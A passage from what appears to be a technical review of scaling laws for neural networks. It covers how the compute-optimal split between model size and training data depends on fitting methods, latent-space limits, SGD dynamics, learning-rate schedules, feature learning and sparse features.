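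Although q doesn't affect the split, including it changes the fitted u and v, and so changes p. On Farseer, the additive fit puts p just under 0.5 and the coupled fit puts it at 0.55, while the estimates that assume no formula give about 0.57. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive fit gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the others give 20 to 40. None of these ratios is very reliable, because that is thousands of times the compute of any run in the main Farseer grid. On SK-Grid, the coupled fit gives 0.46, so the best ratio drifts in the opposite direction from the coupled fit on Farseer. The solvable model's 0.5 falls between the two coupled fits, but neither dataset shows the exactly constant ratio it implies.

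The compute-optimal split estimated from Chinchilla's runs depends less on the fitting method. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the additive formula fits these 245 runs relatively poorly, and that a separate curve for each model size, with a data exponent that varies with N, fits much better. Some of the improvement comes from the larger number of fitted constants. But a neural network fitted to the same losses, with no formula imposed, gives roughly the same split as the additive formula, for which p = 0.513, so the additive formula can give nearly the right allocation even if its form is wrong.

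In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) found that Kaplan's form predicts less accurately than Chinchilla's. They trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to runs at 12 fixed ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, and predicted runs that did not follow these ratios. The average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.50 for Kaplan's form and 0.78 for Chinchilla's.

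This is weak evidence against coupling. The fitted Kaplan formula has no floor, whereas the Chinchilla formula does, so the comparison changes two things at once. In some of the Kaplan fits, the fitting program also left two constants almost exactly at their random starting values. Embeddings made up 67% to 99% of the parameters, a far larger share than is typical of large models. *Skaling* makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only q, and it uses much larger models.

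Researchers who always scale data in proportion to model size (equiparameterization) can't use those experiments to check that rule. If every run has D = rN, the solvable model's loss becomes L_0(1 + 1/r)^α·N^(−α), a single power law from which nobody could recover the separate effects of size and data. Kricheli and colleagues proved that fits of several scaling laws have this problem when all runs share one ratio of data to size, and that it worsens as the exponents for size and data approach each other.

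The effect on p can be large. For small models trained on Wikipedia, the additive formula gave p = 0.36 when fitted to the runs at fixed ratios and 0.68 when fitted to a grid that varied size and data independently. Chinchilla's runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, enough to pass Kricheli and colleagues' test for sufficient variety. But variety may matter less for larger models. In ten public collections of training runs, subsets in which size and data varied more freely gave better predictions of held-out losses only about half the time.

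### When the model or the data outgrow the latent space

The correction for a finite number of latent components, M, subtracts L_0/M^α from the loss. This amount doesn't depend on N or D, so the best split stays the same. In the earlier example, setting M = 6,000 lowers the loss by about 8% and leaves the optimum at 1,000 features and 1,000 samples.

The corrected formula applies only while N and D are both below M, and it is inaccurate near that limit. At N = D = M it still gives a loss of L_0(2^α − 1)/M^α, but with noiseless labels the true loss is zero once both exceed M, so there is no longer a trade-off between N and D to optimize.

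With noisy labels, the split between N and D still matters once both exceed M, but proportional growth is no longer optimal. The ridgeless loss is then (σ_ε²/2)/(D/M − 1), which doesn't depend on N. The best model stays just above M features, and all further compute should go into data, so p falls to zero. Maloney and colleagues pointed out that the switch to a loss falling as 1/D would slow progress if α > 1 but speed it up if α < 1. For language models, the sign of having reached M would therefore be that additional data suddenly became more useful.

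Maloney and colleagues left the measurement of M to later work. If their model described language, with one token counting as one sample, the absence of such a sign would put M well above the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. Existing estimates of the intrinsic dimension of data can't replace a measurement of M. Researchers can estimate that dimension from how quickly the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as a dataset grows, but in their simulations this rate depended on α and not on M.

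Fitting the corrected formula to language models would not be enough to find M. Runs well below M determine only the difference E − L_0/M^α, so the correction cannot be separated from the floor E. To find M, someone would have to train a model large enough, on enough data, for the power law to break.

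## What changes when training steps cost compute

Maloney, Roberts and Sully's rule leaves out the compute needed to find the best weights for a dataset. Practitioners train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a related method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of samples, and each adjustment uses compute. One-pass SGD uses each sample once, so with a fixed batch size the number of steps t is proportional to D, and compute grows as Nt.

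Gradient descent is slow to learn directions in which the data hardly vary, because they contribute little to the gradient. With a learning rate η, the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ_i shrinks with the number of steps t roughly as e^(−ηλ_i·t). Since λ_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), learning direction i takes a number of steps proportional to i^(1+α). After t steps, gradient descent has learned only about the first t^(1/(1+α)) directions, whereas an exact solution on t samples would capture about t. For α = 1 and t = 10,000, that is about 100 directions instead of 10,000.

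This changes the best split. A model with N features can represent about N directions, and SGD needs about N^(1+α) steps to learn them. With fewer steps some of the features go to waste, and with more steps there is little left for the model to learn. Data should therefore grow as N^(1+α), which makes compute grow as N^(2+α), and

p = 1/(2+α).

The loss at the best split is proportional to N^(−α), so it falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). Two 2024 papers solved closely related training problems. This formula follows from both once their notation is translated, though neither states it for the original model.

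### The original model in two theories of training

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed gradient descent on random features whose eigenvalues fall as k^(−b). In their model the k-th direction contributes an amount proportional to k^(−a) to the variance of the labels. Unless the task is unusually easy, the loss falls as

- t^(−(a−1)/b) when training time is the bottleneck,
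- P^(−(a−1)) when the number of distinct samples P is the bottleneck, and
- N^(−(a−1)) when model size is the bottleneck.

One-pass training has no separate data bottleneck, so only training time and model size limit the loss. Setting their two loss terms equal gives t ∝ N^b. With C = Nt, the best N grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the loss falls as C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)). In the original model, the label weights all have the same typical size, so the label spectrum decays at the same rate as the data spectrum and a = b = 1+α. Substituting these values gives the formula above.

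The label exponent a affects how fast the loss falls but not the split. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the dependence on b in simulations with 32 to 1,024 features. They also measured both exponents for an image-recognition network on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues fell as k^(−2.0), and the part of the labels that the top k directions don't explain fell as k^(−0.15). Those values imply p = 1/3 and a loss that falls as C^(−0.05), which matched a linearised version of the network. Networks that learned their features improved faster with compute.

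They considered their result consistent with a small asymmetry in Chinchilla's measurements. That support has since weakened, because the asymmetry came mostly from the mistaken estimate of 0.46.

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied one-pass SGD on the same kind of features and found two further terms in the loss. (Elliot Paquette, the first author, also co-wrote the 2026 theorem on the spectrum of random features.) Their labels have weights that fall as i^(−β), and their own α is half the slope of the eigenvalues, so 2α_Paquette = 1+α. In terms of the spectral exponent α, the loss is, up to constants, the sum of:

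- a capacity term, which remains after unlimited training because the model has too few features: N^(−(α+2β)) if β < 1/2, and N^(−(1+α)) otherwise;
- a time term, from directions that training has not yet reached: t^(−(α+2β)/(1+α));
- a distortion term, N^(−1)·t^(−α/(1+α)), which arises because random features spread a small part of the leading directions over many slow ones, and which matters only if β > 1/2 and α > 0;
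- a noise term, from estimating each gradient on a few samples: t^(−(1+2α)/(1+α)).

Which terms dominate depends on α and β. Paquette and colleagues divided the possibilities into four phases, two of which have subphases.

| Phase | Spectrum and labels | Terms that balance at the best split | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | α > 0, β < 1/2 | time and capacity | 1/(2+α) |
| Ib | α < 0, β < 1/2 | time and capacity | 1/2 |
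| II | α > 0, β between 1/2 and (1+α)/2 | time and distortion | 2β/(1+α+2β) |
| III | α > 0, β > (1+α)/2 | noise and distortion | 1/2 |
| IVa | α between −0.41 and 0, β > 1/2 | noise and capacity | 1/2 |
| Ic, IVb | still flatter spectra, β > 1/2 | varies | depends on α and β |

The original model has α > 0 and, because its label weights do not shrink, β = 0, which puts it in Phase Ia. The time and capacity terms become t^(−α/(1+α)) and N^(−α), as in Bordelon and colleagues' theory. The distortion term is absent, and the noise term falls too quickly to matter. The two papers' results therefore match for the original model but differ for some easier tasks, for which Bordelon and colleagues' calculation leaves out distortion and noise.

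Paquette and colleagues emphasised that p = 1/2 in all of Phases Ib, III and IVa, whatever the exponents, and suggested that this might be a universal law behind Chinchilla's result. But Phases Ib and IVa require α < 0, where the total variance of the data grows without limit as latent components are added, and the learning rate must shrink to compensate. Phase III allows α > 0, but only if the labels depend mainly on the leading directions. For α = 1, the label weights must fall faster than 1/i. Even in Phase III, p = 1/2 has a different cause from Maloney and colleagues' rule. The noise term falls faster than the distortion term by exactly one power of t, and the distortion term has a factor of 1/N, so the two are equal when N ∝ t.

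Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, remark that one-pass SGD gives p = 1/2 in this framework too, and cite both 2024 papers. This holds in Phase III but not in Phase Ia, where the original model belongs.

Paquette and colleagues also tried two of Chinchilla's estimation methods on their model, at the boundary between Phases II and III, where theory gives exactly 0.5. With models of 200 to 12,800 parameters, the envelope of the training curves gave 0.508 and the equal-compute curves gave 0.525. The second error, 0.025, is about as large as the gap between 0.5 and the original model's 0.48 for α = 0.1.

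They warned that measured exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Near a boundary between phases, the drift can last over enormous ranges of compute. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that about 1,000 parameters are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. That would be accurate enough to distinguish p = 1/3 from 1/2, but not 0.48 from 1/2.

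### How far the split moves

The size of the change depends on α. With a thousand times the compute, an exact solution that required only ND compute would use 32 times as many features and 32 times as many samples. For α = 1, one-pass SGD should use 10 times as many features and 100 times as many samples. For α = 0.1, the factors are 27 and 37. As α approaches zero, p approaches 1/2, because the eigenvalues fall almost as slowly as 1/i and SGD learns nearly one new direction per step.

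An exact solver would avoid the slow learning, but it takes about N²D operations, so its loss would fall as C^(−α/3). With SGD, the loss falls as C^(−α/(2+α)), which is faster when α < 1. Language models seem to have spectra this flat, so SGD uses compute more efficiently for them, even though it extracts less from each sample.

The theory also predicts that in one-pass training with plain SGD, loss falls more slowly with data than with model size, because the data exponent is α/(1+α) while the size exponent stays at α. If α is 0.348, the size exponent in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Chinchilla, the theory gives a data exponent of 0.26 and p = 0.43, well below the fitted values of 0.366 and 0.513. Chinchilla's runs therefore don't show the predicted asymmetry, at least if the fitted size exponent is the right value for α. With Kaplan's much smaller exponents, the asymmetry would be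 too slight to detect.

### Better schedules and momentum

Both 2024 theories cover fairly simple training, usually with a constant learning rate. But language model training uses neither plain SGD nor a constant rate. The next table compares training methods using the original model's spectrum and random labels. The results for noisy labels apply to the loss above the noise floor.

| Training method | Labels | Best number of steps or samples | p | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
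|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, if it cost only ND | clean | N | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-pass SGD | clean | N^(1+α) | 1/(2+α) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| One-pass SGD, best constant learning rate | noisy | N^(1+2α) | 1/(2+2α) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| One-pass SGD, best schedule | noisy | N^(1+α) | 1/(2+α) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SGD with learned features | clean | N^(1/2+α) | 2/(3+2α) | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The results for noisy labels come from *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026), which derives the learning rate at every step that gives the lowest final loss. A high learning rate reaches more directions, but it also makes the weights jump around in response to random errors in the labels. A constant rate has to compromise between these effects, while a schedule can start high and finish low.

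With the best schedule, p = 1/(1 + max(a, b)). If b is larger than a, this schedule keeps the learning rate at its highest stable value for nearly the whole run and lowers it in a final stretch, which takes up a smaller fraction of longer runs. If a is larger, the learning rate falls throughout, and longer runs need a lower starting rate. In the original model, a = b = 1+α, so a good schedule restores p = 1/(2+α) but cannot raise it further. When a > b, increasing the batch size during training can reduce the number of consecutive steps but not the number of samples needed, so the split is the same.

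For a = b, the best rate that any method can guarantee from D samples with noisy labels is D^(−α/(1+α)), and SGD with the best schedule already achieves it. Maloney and colleagues' rule that N and D grow equally therefore requires clean labels as well as training steps that take no compute. The same limit explains why the exact solution without a penalty had the same exponent, 1/(2+α), when its labels were noisy.

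Bordelon and Mori looked for signs of the two regimes in real networks. For image classifiers on CIFAR-5M, the best starting learning rate hardly changed with the length of training once they used a decaying schedule, as the theory predicts for b > a. For transformers with 125 million non-embedding parameters, trained on web text, the best starting rate kept falling as training got longer, as the theory predicts for a > b. If the theory applied directly, p would be 1/(1+a) for language, which is lower than 1/(1+b). But the transformers used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, and the theory covers only SGD.

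Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update, is a more promising way to speed up the slow directions. With small batches and a fixed averaging window, it helps little because it is equivalent to SGD with a different learning rate. Bordelon and Mori therefore let the momentum vary during training. In their numerical results, the loss fell faster only when a < b, so this method should not help the original model with noisy labels, which has a = b. They found no formula for the improved exponent, so they could not give one for p either.

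*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* applies an idea from this random-feature model to transformers. Its optimizer averages gradients over a window that grows in proportion to the time already spent training. Without damping, this method diverges in the random-feature model because noise from old gradients accumulates, so the optimizer multiplies the momentum by a factor that grows only as t^(1−κ), with κ between 0 and 1.

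On transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the new optimizer to reach the same loss. The new optimizer's advantage grew with scale when κ = 0.85, as it would if the loss exponent had improved, but shrank when κ = 0.75. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so the experiments cannot show whether the new optimizer changes the best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

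In the original model, D samples cannot determine more than D directions, whatever the optimizer. The random labels depend equally on the weights of all directions, so nothing else makes up for the directions left undetermined. The best D must therefore grow at least as fast as N. If compute is proportional to ND, a better optimizer can raise p from 1/(2+α) to at most 1/2.

### Features that change and features that are rare

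Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, trained the features along with the weights on them. They had to restrict the updates so that the learner could strengthen or weaken combinations of its initial features but never leave the space those features span. Without this restriction, a model with a single feature could fit the entire target, and the loss would not follow a scaling law in N.

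Feature learning changes the exponents only for hard tasks, those with a < b+1. On these tasks, the learned features keep growing in strength during training. This acts like a rising learning rate, so SGD reaches the later directions sooner. The original model's task is always hard, because a = b. With feature learning, its loss would fall with time as t^(−2α/(1+2α)) instead of t^(−α/(1+α)), while the effect of model size would stay the same. Balancing the effects of training time and model size gives p = 2/(3+2α). At α = 1, feature learning raises p from 0.33 to 0.40, and the loss falls as C^(−0.40) instead of C^(−0.33).

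The formula exceeds 1/2 when α < 1/2, which conflicts with the limit set by the number of samples. That limit also applies to learned features, because every update in this model lies in a space spanned by the samples seen so far. The value of 0.63 for α = 0.1 can apply only to steps, and only if the batch grows during training. If the budget is measured in samples, p is at most 1/2 even when α < 1/2.

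Bordelon and colleagues tested the predicted speedup in nonlinear networks. The predicted time exponents fitted four-layer networks trained on functions on a circle and image networks trained on an enlarged MNIST. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first, then fell faster than predicted. These experiments support the idea that learned features speed up training on hard tasks, but they varied training time and did not measure p. The CIFAR-5M result suggests that real networks learn features outside the space spanned by their initial ones. If so, the exponent for model size could change too, and p could rise or fall.

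The data can also make N and D unequal when training is free. In the original model every latent component is present in every example, but much of what a language model has to learn is rare. Sous and Winer give the example of the word "pheochromocytoma" (an uncommon tumour), which appears in few texts but is very informative when it does. In their model, component j is nonzero with probability j^(−(1+α_1)), so a larger α_1 makes components rarer. A second exponent, α_2, sets the size of each component when it is present.

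If α_1 > 0, D samples contain only about D^(1/(1+α_1)) different components, and no training method can learn the weight of a component that never appears. N features still capture about N directions. The exponent for size is therefore α_N = 1+α_1+α_2, while the exponent for data is smaller, α_D = α_N/(1+α_1). The best D grows as N^(1+α_1), and for C = ND

p = 1/(2+α_1).

This looks like the formula for SGD, with the rarity of the features in place of the spectral exponent. Sous and Winer assumed the compute used by an exact solver, ND·min(N, D), which gives 1/(3+α_1) instead. D and N are related in the same way under either assumption.

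In a test with a nonlinear map, most of the asymmetry disappeared because the loss fell more slowly with model size. For α_1 = 1 and α_2 = 0.3, the linear theory gives exponents of 2.3 for size and 1.15 for data, so p = 1/3 at C = ND. With random ReLU features, the measured exponents were about 1.5 and 1.2, which would put p at 0.44.

Sous and Winer suggest that training with only a few passes may hide the effect of sparsity. A rough comparison at the same exponents supports this. The eigenvalues fall as j^(−3.3), so t steps of gradient descent would learn only about t^(0.30) directions, while t samples reveal about t^(0.5) components. Slow training would therefore limit learning more than the rarity of the features, which would affect the split only with a much faster optimizer or many passes over the data.
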